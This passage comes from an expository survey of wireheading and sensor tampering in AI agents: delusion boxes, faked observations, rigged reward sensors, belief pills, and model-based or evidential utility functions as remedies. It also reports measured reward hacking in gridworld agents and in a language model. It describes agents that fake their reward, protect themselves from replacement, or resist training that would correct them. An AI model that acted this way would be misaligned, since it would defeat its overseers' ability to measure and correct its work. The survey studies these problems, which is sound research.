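Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs where they can. *Model-based Utility Functions* remarks that the arguments about the first three agents are written formally but are not complete proofs. The main gap is the assumption that the agent will become confident enough that the box exists. An agent that earns a good reward from the start may never explore enough to find the box. But once the reward-seeking agent is confident, the result is hard to dispute, because the agent cares only about a number that it can set to the maximum.

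The result for the goal-seeking agent is narrower than the agent's name suggests. Someone with the ordinary goal of climbing a mountain would not achieve it by watching a film of the view from the top. Ring and Orseau's agent, however, counts its goal as reached when its observations match a pattern, and its utility function ignores the agent's actions. A utility function that used the full history, including actions, could assign no utility to the observations that followed when the agent sent the box a program.

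Everitt and colleagues show that a function of this kind exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can be defined to reward the agent only while it follows that policy. This is little help in practice, since a designer who knew the policy could program it in directly. Hibbard proposes computing utility from a model of the world that the agent infers, which does not require the designer to know the policy.

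Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their arguments do not support this conclusion, because the three agents that fail all score some feature of their observations. Ring and Orseau do not consider an agent whose utility depends on the tank, or one that checks its own actions for tampering.

### Agents that can be destroyed

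So far, a deluded agent has faced no danger. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the inner environment, where other things can overwrite it. Each action now includes a proposal for the agent's next code, and each observation includes the code that will actually run.

They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the same as it was at the start and 0 otherwise. In one special case, they argue, the best policy for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is exactly the same as the best policy for the survival agent. The case has two conditions:

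- The only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0.
- The agent can alter its reward and still receive accurate information about the inner environment.

The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1 while its code is intact, but the reward is 0 if the simpleton replaces that code. Its utility therefore matches the survival agent's at every step, so the two agents behave the same way.

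This helps answer the objection to the delusion box that an agent needs accurate observations to act, and so has a reason not to corrupt them. The reward-seeking agent does have that reason, but only for information that bears on its survival. A tank agent that had faked its reward would watch the door in case the owner came in to repair the damage, but it would have no reason to check the water unless a flood could harm it.

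The objection works better for the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, because they have to replace the observations they would use to detect danger. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue its goal honestly if that were not too dangerous. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because observing a complicated world causes the prediction errors it wants to avoid, but it is exposed to danger if it stops observing. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep learning, but survival alone does not satisfy it, so it does not become a survival agent.

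A survival agent can also become too cautious to learn. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment that deletes the agent's code whenever it takes a certain action, then restores the code one step later. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out whether the danger has passed. An agent this cautious might also never discover a delusion box.

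The equivalence between seeking reward and seeking survival depends on what would happen after the agent was replaced. If the simpleton left the box showing a reward of 1, the reward-seeking agent would lose no utility by being replaced, because its utility is the reward that arrives, whatever code is running. It would then have a reason to protect the box but not itself.

Whether an agent avoids its own end also depends on the utility it assigns to histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which an agent can take a reward of 1 at each step, or try for a reward of 2 with a one-half chance that the history ends before the reward arrives. Each step's reward has half the weight of the one before, starting at 1/2. Always playing safe has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risk has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The agent plays safe, although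 nobody gave it a desire to survive, because a history that has ended brings no more reward. If every reward were negative, ending early would give a higher total, and Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work that found suicidal behaviour in such agents.

### Later work on embedded agents

Like someone playing a video game, the original AIXI acts on its world but assumes that nothing in that world can change how it thinks. Real agents are "embedded", meaning that they are part of the world they act on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant of AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that tries to predict a single sequence containing both its own actions and its observations.

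They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this variant can fail to learn a world in which every observation copies the agent's last action. With a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities sum to 1, the variant learns to predict any deterministic environment it can keep interacting with, whatever the actions. The agent's own choices might never produce the sequences that cause the failure, so it is not known whether the unadjusted agent would have trouble in practice.

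These results do not change what a reward-seeking agent would do with a delusion box, because the new variant still maximises the reward in its observations. A learning failure could leave it unsure that the box exists, which would lower P but would not change the threshold for using the box.

Embeddedness matters more for the survival result. An agent that takes its own policy as fixed cannot foresee that someone might overwrite it, so it has no reason to guard against this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a related limitation of AIXI, which considers only environments that are easier to compute than AIXI itself. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any environment that contains another AIXI, so it might misjudge a threat from an agent like itself.

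### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues analyse the same problem, sensor tampering, for an agent whose reward comes from a separate function that takes its observations as input. They call it tampering with the function's input.

It is not obvious what counts as tampering with an input. An agent changes its observations whenever it turns its head, which is usually harmless. Taping a photograph over a camera is a problem, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering by how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. They write Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ contains those features and Θₜ describes how they produce the observation. The agent tampers if it moves Θₜ outside the range its designer intended.

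Their example is a version of the grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent now sees only four squares, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in its view, and stepping on another adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, like small pictures taped to its camera lens. If it tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

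The intended solution is to push the real diamond into the goal area, which takes one step up and one to the right. But the agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to look at the goal area. The reward function works exactly as written, counting the diamonds in the agent's view.

An agent can also exploit a mistake in what the reward function rewards, while its observations remain accurate. For example, if the function mistakenly rewarded diamonds next to the goal area, the agent could collect the unearned reward with a clean lens.

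### Shared and separate sensors

In that grid, the agent and the reward function share a sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that sharing weakens the incentive to tamper, because the agent may need the information that tampering would destroy. The incentive is stronger if the reward function has its own sensor, because the agent can corrupt that one without affecting its own observations.

Suppose the tank can overflow, and an overflow would wreck the device that pays the agent. Over ten days, an honest agent earns an average of 0.8 a day, or 8 in total. An agent that wedges the needle earns 1 a day as long as the device works. If it has no other gauge, it cannot see the water rising, and each day the tank has a 30 percent chance of overflowing before the evening's payment. Its expected total is 0.7 + 0.7² + … + 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.3. If it has its own gauge, it can stop every overflow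 and earn 10.

| | Honest work | Wedge the needle |
|---|---|---|
| One shared gauge | 8 | About 2.3 |
| Separate gauges | 8 | 10 |

An agent that cares only about its reward behaves honestly when it has one gauge and cheats when it has two. Its honesty with one gauge doesn't mean it has come to care about the water.

Sharing a sensor protects the evaluator only if faking the reward destroys something the agent needs. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents tampering as a function that turns the reward a judge gives into the reward the agent observes. In one of its examples, the function always returns the same reward, so the agent can no longer learn what the judge thought. But an agent that adds 20 litres to every gauge reading can still recover the true reading by subtracting 20, provided it remembers the change. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent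 avoids the problem in another way, by changing only the reward and not its other observations.

A designer might still choose separate sensors, because the agent may find it harder to reach a sensor it doesn't carry. The agent would then have fewer opportunities to tamper, but more reason to use any that remain.

### Faked observations in trained systems

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tomato-watering task with a small delusion box, a bucket that makes every square look watered. Each watered tomato has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, and the agent's reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, and both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

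The agents' choice of the bucket doesn't clearly show what they were pursuing. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket was not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. An agent that cared about tomatoes but had learned about them only from these observations might make the same choice.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the task without training them on it. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 for tomatoes that looked watered and 3.41 for tomatoes that really were. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. Çağatan and Zhao consider the gap in GPT-5-mini's scores consistent with exploiting the observations. But the prompt did not describe the task or its rewards, and a model could have scored about 55 for apparently watered tomatoes. GPT-5-mini fell far short of full use of the bucket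 and may not have understood the bucket's effect.

Limiting the reward available from tampering might seem to be a simple safeguard. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this on agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for finishing, the agents got a reward for relieving three artificial needs, such as the need to see something new. Each need started at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" D was the sum of their squares, or 0.75. The reward at each step was the fall in D, so over an episode of T steps the rewards added up to

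(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T,

which can never exceed 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero. This changed what the reward function read but left the function alone.

Agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it, even though tampering should have done little harm here. Each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked had a solution that included one or two resets and was worth at least 1.46.

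The agents' behaviour stayed close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than chance, so they were not calculatedly choosing illusion over reality. They had apparently failed to learn that finishing the task was worth more. When Metoyer added a penalty for each reset, the agents succeeded in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

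## Utility computed from an inferred model of the world

The agents that use the delusion box all score some feature of their observations. People often judge how things are going by using a mental model of the world instead. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard writes that his dogs are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he concludes that they are. He is relying on a model of his house that he built from earlier observations. If he watches a film, he will see things that aren't happening, but they will change his idea of the story and not his idea of the house. Hibbard proposes building artificial agents that work in a similar way.

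### Two steps

Ideally, an agent would compute its utility from the actual state of the environment, but no agent has direct access to that state. Hibbard's substitute has two steps.

First, the agent looks for the most probable model of its environment, given its history h. A model is a program q, which may involve chance, and the agent picks the program with the highest value of

Pr(h | q) × 2^(−|q|).

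The first factor is the probability that the program would produce the agent's observations given the agent's actions. The second factor favours short programs, since |q| is the program's length in bits.

Second, the agent averages a utility function over the model's hidden states. If z is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ_z Pr(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

Suppose an agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 produces this sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that tosses a fair coin produces it with probability 0.125. If the first program is one bit longer, its prior probability is half as high, so the agent adopts the coin program. After 30 observations, 24 of them 1s, the first program is over 300 times as likely as the coin program to have produced the data, so the agent adopts it despite the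 extra bit.

In the second step, a tank agent's utility function could assign a utility of 1 to hidden states in which the tank is full. The agent would then gain nothing by wedging the needle, because its history would include wedging it.

The agent has to learn its model, so the designer cannot write a utility function in terms of it beforehand. Instead, the designer writes a description, such as "the water in the tank", which the agent later matches to part of the model. Until the model is good enough, the agent's goal is to learn.

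### A variable the agent never sees

Hibbard's first example is an environment with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is either true or false. At every step:

- s becomes true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, this rule fails and s takes the opposite value.
- r takes the old value of s.
- v takes the old value of r.

The agent observes s and v but never r. At each step it guesses whether r is true, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent has a delusion box, which lets it replace both observations with any values it chooses. None of its actions affect s, r or v.

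The agent can work out most of this itself. While the first rule holds, the variables usually run through a cycle of seven combinations. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so there must be a third that the agent cannot see. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps and then stops, the cycle has usually continued undisturbed, which shows that faking changed only what the agent saw. Hibbard also wrote a short program that tested 1,458 candidates for the simplest rules that might explain the cycle, and only the correct rules did.

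An agent that keeps looking always knows r, because r is the value s had one step earlier, so its utility is 1 at every step. If it starts faking its observations, its first guess is still right, since it saw the last value of s. After that it has to calculate s from its model, and any unseen failure of the first rule can make it guess wrong. Its next four guesses are right with probability 0.99, 0.99, 0.9802 and 0.9706. (The third is 0.99² + 0.01², the probability that neither or both of two possible failures occurred.) After about a hundred steps the probability is about 0.66, and it keeps falling towards 0.5. The agent therefore doesn't fake its observations.

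The example easily produces this result because the agent's utility depends on guessing correctly. Hibbard says that agents of this kind generally need to estimate the hidden state more precisely to get more utility. But an agent that wants a full tank gains nothing just by becoming surer of how full the tank is. If it thinks the tank has a 0.8 chance of being full, its expected utility is 0.8 whether or not it looks, because it has a 0.8 chance of finding the tank full. Looking helps only if the agent can act on what it sees. A better explanation of why this agent leaves the needle alone is that wedging it adds no water to the tank.

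In Hibbard's second example, the utility function refers to something the agent does observe. The agent has to predict, one step ahead, a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. An agent that fakes its observations averages 0.5. It could easily make every observation match its prediction, but this would not raise its utility. When the agent overwrites the observation for a step or two, the old value returns afterwards, so the agent learns that a separate variable lies behind the observation. That variable matches the utility function's description, "the environment variable that is observed".

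### Limits of the argument

Hibbard gives examples but does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids delusion. In an appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter give a short general argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state and a delusion, which is whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, expected utility does not depend on the delusion, so the agent has no incentive to create one. They compare this to Nozick's experience machine, which they think a reward maximiser would enter but an agent that scores world states would not.

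The condition on the utility function matters because the gauge is also part of the world. A utility function on world states can give 1 to every state in which the needle points to full, and an agent with that function would wedge the needle there, however good its model was. Everitt and Hutter construct a similar function that scores whatever reward the agent's sensors output. Using a model lets a designer define utility in terms of the water, but the designer still has to write the function that way.

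In a world without chance, Hibbard's agent also loses its reason to keep observing. If the first rule in his first example never failed, an agent that had learned the rules could calculate r forever without further observations, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by faking them.

The designer's description also has to match exactly one thing in the learned model. "The variable that is not observed" works in the first example because the model has only one such variable. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write better descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photograph. Even a good description may fail to match anything in a later, better model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based utility function, though Hibbard points out that they could not write a good function of observations either.

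Finally, the model has to be accurate. No known algorithm finds the most probable program, so real agents have to settle for an approximation. Coincidences can mislead even an ideal agent. If the rare failures in the first example happened to coincide with guesses of "true", the agent might conclude that its guesses caused them. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding themselves, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

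### The belief pill

Suppose the tank agent can take a pill that makes it certain the tank is full. If the agent is a computer program, the pill is an edit to its memory. The pill does nothing to the tank, which is empty. Repairing the pump still fills the tank with probability 0.8, and the agent will then find out whether the repair worked.

The agent might score the future with the beliefs it has now. If Pr(s | a) is the probability it now gives to state s resulting from action a, the value of the action is

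Σ_s Pr(s | a) × U(s).

Or it might predict what it will believe later, and score those beliefs. If b′ is a possible later belief state, the value of the action is

Σ_b′ Pr(b′ | a) × Σ_s b′(s) × U(s).

| What the agent scores | Repair the pump | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| The future, as its present model predicts it | 0.8 | 0 |
| The beliefs it will have later | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 | 1 |

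The agent that scores its later beliefs takes the pill, even though it knows that the tank will be empty.

The two scores agree about the repair. They always agree if the agent's beliefs change only as the rules of probability require, because an agent that now gives the tank a 0.8 chance of being full must then expect its later probability to average 0.8. Defining rewards for belief states, as Kaelbling and colleagues do, is therefore usually harmless. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses the same definition, and beliefs follow the rules of probability there too. The pill, however, changes the agent's beliefs in a way those rules don't allow.

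Some practical methods also base rewards on beliefs. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses "reward machines", which divide a task into stages and give rewards for moving between them. When the agent's information about the stage is noisy, it keeps a probability for each stage and receives the expected reward. Under one of the paper's assumptions, this reward depends only on how the probabilities of the final stages change. This is a sensible way to deal with noise, but if an agent could make itself believe that it had finished, it would be rewarded even if the belief were false.

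Hibbard's agent would refuse the pill if its model was right about what the pill does. It computes utility from a whole predicted history, which includes taking the pill. Its model assigns probability 0 to a full tank after that history, whatever the agent would believe by then.

An agent that scores the future with its present model doesn't necessarily value true beliefs for their own sake. It would take a different pill that made it overconfident if overconfidence raised its chance of repairing the pump from 0.8 to 0.9. It is also vulnerable to the first pill. If a vandal gave it that pill overnight, it would be certain in the morning that the tank was full, and would leave the pump alone.

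The agent that scores its later beliefs gets exactly what it wants from the pill, because its utility function depends only on those beliefs. Its goal resembles subjective satisfaction, which is wanting something and believing that one has it, but the agent has no desire about the tank comparable to the novelist's desire about her husband.

### Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs

Everitt and colleagues study a version of Hibbard's proposal in which a separate reward function takes the agent's belief state as its input. One difficulty is that the same numbers can represent different beliefs in different predictive models. For example, if the agent is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, one model might store that belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, the same reward function would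 encourage the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the world had changed. The model might change because the agent tampered with it, or just because training continued.

An agent that plans for changes to its predictive model may want to preserve the model. It foresees that a later model would lead it to act differently, and it uses its present model to judge the results of those actions. It could also protect its goal by making sure that someone changes the reward function to match the new model. An agent that plans as if its present model will guide all its later actions has no incentive to influence the model. Everitt and colleagues derive both results for a fixed reward function and a private predictive model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second result also requires that the agent not treat its future models as evidence about the world.

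Neither agent has a reason to seek out the belief pill, because each scores the future with its present model. The agent that plans for changes has a reason to refuse the pill, because the pill would stop it from working on the pump. But for the same reason it may resist training that would make its model more accurate.

An agent with an accurate model can still exploit a reward function that misreads its beliefs. The belief state may be the internal state of a neural network, made up of thousands of unlabelled numbers. Suppose a designer trains a reward function to recognise beliefs about full tanks, using examples in which the tank contained either water or air. If the agent fills the tank with sand, it will know the tank contains sand, but its belief state will be unlike any of the examples, and the reward function may classify the tank as full. Everitt and colleagues think designers can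 solve this problem in principle. If the agent doesn't tamper with its model, the relationship between world states and belief states stays stable, so a reward function can learn to interpret the belief states.

The belief state must also track the right facts. Training a model only to predict observations doesn't encourage it to represent the water unless the water might affect what the agent sees later. In the grid world where the agent can stick fake diamonds on its lens, adding a fifth fake clears its view. What it sees after that depends on where the real diamonds are, so a good predictive model will track them. A reward function can also give reward only when it is clear that the task is complete, which gives the agent an incentive to produce evidence of completion where such evidence is possible.

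### Reward as evidence of a hidden utility

Everitt and colleagues find two general ways to remove the incentive to tamper. An agent can judge future situations with its current reward function or model, as in the cases above. Alternatively, it can aim at a hidden quantity that it cannot influence. They think the second way is harder to specify and takes more computation, but it lets the agent learn what its goal is.

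Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose a method of this kind, called value reinforcement learning. Their agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. A "principal", such as a chess judge, sees the state and sends the state's true utility as a reward. The agent's sensors may alter this reward, and the agent receives only the result, r.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One set, B, predicts what will happen, including the probability B(r | s) that the agent will receive reward r in state s. The other set, C, assigns a probability to each candidate utility function. From C the agent can calculate C(r | s), the probability that the true utility of state s is r.

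An agent that treats the reward as evidence about its utility function can still prefer to rig its sensor. In one of the paper's examples, a chess agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. It can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0 on both, or it can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game fits only the second utility function, so the agent expects to become certain that losing was good, and it values this plan at 1.

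Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that learns from reward in this way values actions exactly as a reward maximiser does. When it receives reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't give s a utility of r. The expected utility of any plan is therefore its expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, in every state that could result, B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r. In the lost game, a reward of 1 has a probability of 1/3 under C but a probability of 1 under B with the rigged sensor, so the agent may not rig the sensor. They compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. If you decided to hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes, you would know in advance what you were going to see.

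Under this restriction, the value of an action simplifies to

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) × Σ_u C(u) × u(s).

The reward no longer appears in the calculation. The agent still learns from the rewards it receives, but it cannot expect its choice of action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor, while the restricted agent could usually choose only states without one.

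The proposal depends on several assumptions:

- B and C agree about every state in which the sensors are intact. A designer can arrange this with the help of a few states that are known to be honest. Two were enough in the simulation, which had ten candidate utility functions.
- At least one of the agent's actions satisfies the restriction.
- The sensors become corrupt only if the agent deliberately corrupts them.
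- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

The method is attractive mainly because the designer doesn't need to list the actions that count as tampering. But some tampering would satisfy the restriction. Suppose a device ignored the judge in lost games and showed 1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. B and C would still agree, though the agent would learn nothing from the reward. The agent has no incentive to install such a device, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't install one by accident.

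A harder problem is that one of the candidate utility functions may assign utility to the reward itself. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers people who send an agent a large reward because something in the world has pleased them. The agent may conclude instead that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

Suppose the tank's owner has a box that sends a 1 whenever the tank is full. The agent doesn't know whether the owner wants water in the tank or wants a 1 to arrive. Both hypotheses predict the same reward whenever the box reports correctly, so years of correct reports leave their relative probabilities unchanged. But if the agent replaces the box and leaves the tank empty, a reward of 1 fits only the second hypothesis. An unrestricted agent that gives this hypothesis any probability w above 0 therefore expects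 that replacing the box would make it certain the hypothesis is true. It values replacing the box at 1 and a repair at 0.8, so it replaces the box. The restriction on actions would prevent this unless w were 1, because the new box would be certain to send a 1. Everitt and Hutter still think that utility functions like the one in the second hypothesis may be a problem for agents that learn values, though the prior probability of these functions may be too low to matter.

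### Evidentialism about reward

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests that reward may be evidence of something else in people and animals too. In standard reinforcement learning, reward both changes the agent's estimates of what is valuable and is what the agent is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx asks what could play both roles in us.

Innate signals, such as those from food, sex and injury, are simple enough to learn from. But if they were also what people ultimately pursue, people would value science and love only as ways to get such signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. Perhaps reward is instead the achievement of goals people acquire, such as their children's well-being. But people presumably acquire these goals by learning, which would already require an objective.

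De Font-Reaulx proposes that innate signals are evidence of a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues. He compares them to retinal signals, which are evidence of how far away things are. A person reaching for a cup uses the light on her retina to find it, but she isn't reaching for a pattern of light. On this view, a faked reward is like an optical illusion, which a person can discount once she knows its source. People can also change their estimates of basic value by reasoning, as when someone reads that a doughnut has 600 calories and wants it less.

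The standard learning rule can stay the same. When state s leads to state s′ and a signal r, the agent adjusts its estimate V(s) in proportion to

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s).

In de Font-Reaulx's version, r is a noisy reading of basic value. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, and r is right on average, the estimates still converge on the correct values. An agent that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule also converges on the correct values if its model is well specified and its evidence isn't systematically misleading.

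If the evidence is systematically misleading, more experience does not help. In de Font-Reaulx's example, basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal depends on sugar. Suppose an apple is really worth 1 and a slice of cake 0.2, but the signals average 0.4 for the apple and 0.9 for the cake. After a thousand meals, the agent will be confident that cake is much better. It has not faked any evidence, and nothing in the signal would make it suspicious. To discover the error, it needs another source of information, such as a book about nutrition.

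De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not fake its own reward, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its goal. But Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted chess agent also treated reward as evidence of a hidden utility, and it rigged its sensor because its method of learning about utility functions made no allowance for fake reward. To make this allowance, an agent would need to know how likely each reading was, given the true reward and the state of its sensors. Everitt and Hutter expect that such an agent would not tamper, but fear that designers could seldom specify those probabilities correctly. De Font-Reaulx's conclusion therefore holds for agents that know how their signals can go wrong, but not for every agent that treats reward as evidence.

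It is also unclear what basic value is. De Font-Reaulx defines it as whatever quantity plays a certain role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. He imagines a man, Kurt, who pursues holiness, and says we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing were holy. Kurt might refuse a pill that made him feel holy, because he believed the feeling would be misleading, and that belief would explain his refusal whether or not it was true. But estimates of basic value can converge on the correct values only if such values exist.

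In an earlier online comment, posted as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx concluded from this view that an agent unsure of its reward signal's accuracy has a reason to avoid irreversible actions. The agent may later learn that what it thought was valuable was not.

### Delusions that the model does not recognise

An agent that computes utility from a model can avoid a delusion box if its model represents the box as a source of false observations. Demski regards this as the easy version of the problem. In the hard version, the agent's model is imperfect, and other situations may work like a delusion box without the model representing them that way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that real agents are part of their environment and so cannot model it in every detail.

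Suppose the tank agent considers fifty plans. Its model assesses forty-nine of them correctly, and the best of these, repairing the pump, has a 0.8 chance of filling the tank with water. The fiftieth plan is to pump in a foam that the model can't distinguish from water. The model gives this plan a value of 1, so the agent chooses it. An agent that wedges the needle knows that the tank is empty, but this agent believes it is full of water. It has no preference for illusions and would have rejected the plan if it had understood what the foam was.

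This differs from an ordinary mistake, such as taking a pistol for a hair dryer, in two ways. First, an agent that picks the plan with the highest score under its model will tend to pick plans whose scores are too high, and the more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one whose score is far too high. Second, the agent's later observations reveal many ordinary mistakes, but not this one. If the agent wrongly thinks that a pump works, it will soon see the water run low. But the foam gives the agent the observations it expected, so it has no reason to revise its model.

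The agent could allow for some mistakes. If it gave every untried plan a 0.3 chance of failing for a reason its model left out, the foam would be worth 0.7, and the agent would repair the pump instead. It could also draw off a bucket and check what was in it. Such precautions work best against mistakes that the agent or its designer can roughly anticipate. Demski asks how to guarantee that an agent also avoids mistakes they can't anticipate, and leaves the question open.

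## Rewriting preferences about hidden states as preferences about histories

An agent that cares how much water is in a tank can judge the amount only from what it has done and seen. Its choices therefore depend on its history and on its prior, the probabilities it started with. This casts doubt on the distinction between preferences about the world and preferences about observations, because any utility function on hidden states may be only a roundabout way of scoring histories.

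### A utility function on histories that makes the same choices

Let U(s) be the utility of world state s. For each history h, define

U*(h) = Σₛ Pr(s | h) × U(s).

This is the expected utility of the hidden state given the history, as in Hibbard's model-based utility. Now take any policy π, a rule that chooses each action from the history so far. Its expected utility is

Σₕ Σₛ Pr(h, s | π) × U(s)

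= Σₕ Pr(h | π) × Σₛ Pr(s | h) × U(s)

= Σₕ Pr(h | π) × U*(h).

By the law of total expectation, averaging within each group and then averaging the results, weighted by group size, gives the overall average. Every policy therefore has the same expected value under U* as under U, as long as the agent computes both with its own prior.

The proof requires Pr(s | h) to be the same for every policy. This holds if the policy affects the world only through the agent's actions, because the history already includes those actions. It might fail if the tank's owner could read the agent's program and topped up the tank himself whenever he disliked it.

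In the tank example, a full tank is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and a repair works with probability 0.8. The history utilities are:

| History | Utility if nobody else has touched the gauge | Utility if someone else may have wedged the needle |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired, reads full | 1 | 0.98 |
| Repaired, reads empty | 0 | 0 |
| Wedged, reads full | 0 | 0 |

With the utilities in the middle column, a repair is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and wedging is worth 0, just as when the agent scores the water. A function of the gauge alone could not give these results, because it would have to give "repaired, reads full" and "wedged, reads full" the same score.

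In the last column, there is a 0.1 chance that someone else had already wedged the needle at "full". After a repair, the gauge reads full if the repair worked, which has probability 0.80, or if it failed and the needle was wedged, which has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Given a repair and a full reading, the tank is full with probability 0.80/0.82, or about 0.98. The repair is still worth 0.82 × 0.80/0.82 = 0.8.

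The two functions agree on average but can assign different values to a particular outcome. In 2 of every 82 cases in which the agent repairs the pump and reads "full", the tank is empty. U then gives 0 and U* gives 0.98. In these cases, an agent that wanted water doesn't get it, even though it makes all the same choices as an agent that wanted a promising history and got one.

### Histories can represent almost anything

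Dewey proved a broader result, that any agent can be written as an observation-utility agent. If an agent's history always determines its next action, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which each action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 to every other history. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly like the original.

The construction is trivial, and it works just as well for a robot that keeps walking into a wall. The robot gets a perfect score on the function built for it. But computing that function requires already knowing what the robot would do, so the function cannot help anyone predict or explain the robot's behaviour.

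Everitt and colleagues use a similar construction against sensor tampering, a history-based reward function that rewards the agent only for following a policy that reliably does the task. In their grid world with fake diamonds, the function would reward the agent only if it stepped up, stepped right and then stopped. In a world that is unknown or involves chance, such a policy usually exists only if the observations carry some information about the task. The method also fails against evaluator tampering, because the original reward function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Designers would have to combine the method with another safeguard, such as having the agent judge its plans by its current reward function.

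Wyeth and Hutter require the utility functions in their generalised version of AIXI to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

They also show that without continuity, an agent may have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing is worth 0. Pressing at step 2 is therefore worth 0.5, and pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9. Whichever step the agent plans to press at, it would do better to wait one more step, so it has no best policy. Continuity fails at the history in which the agent never presses, because that history is worth 0 while others that match it for a million steps are worth almost 1.

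### A difference in content

If an agent has a fixed prior and acts only through its listed actions, nobody can tell from its choices whether it scores the water or scores histories by how likely they make it that there is water. But these results don't support the idea that every preference is really about observations. A history utility can represent any behaviour, so finding one that fits an agent is no evidence about what the agent cares about. The gauge-scoring agent also behaves differently from the other two, because it wedges the needle.

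The two preferences still differ in content and in what they explain. The short description "the tank should be full" explains why a reading of "full" is worth 0.98 after a repair and nothing after wedging. Without it, U* is a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern. Similarly, a mother's wish that her son be safe could be turned into a ranking of everything she might do and hear, but she would still rank things that way because she wants him to be safe.

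The content matters in practice when someone corrects the agent's prior. Suppose the agent has repaired the pump and the gauge reads full. It can leave, or it can give up 0.05 in utility to lift the lid and, if the tank is empty, repair the pump again with the usual chance of success. With the original prior, leaving is worth 0.976 and lifting the lid is worth 0.976 + 0.024 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.945, so the agent leaves.

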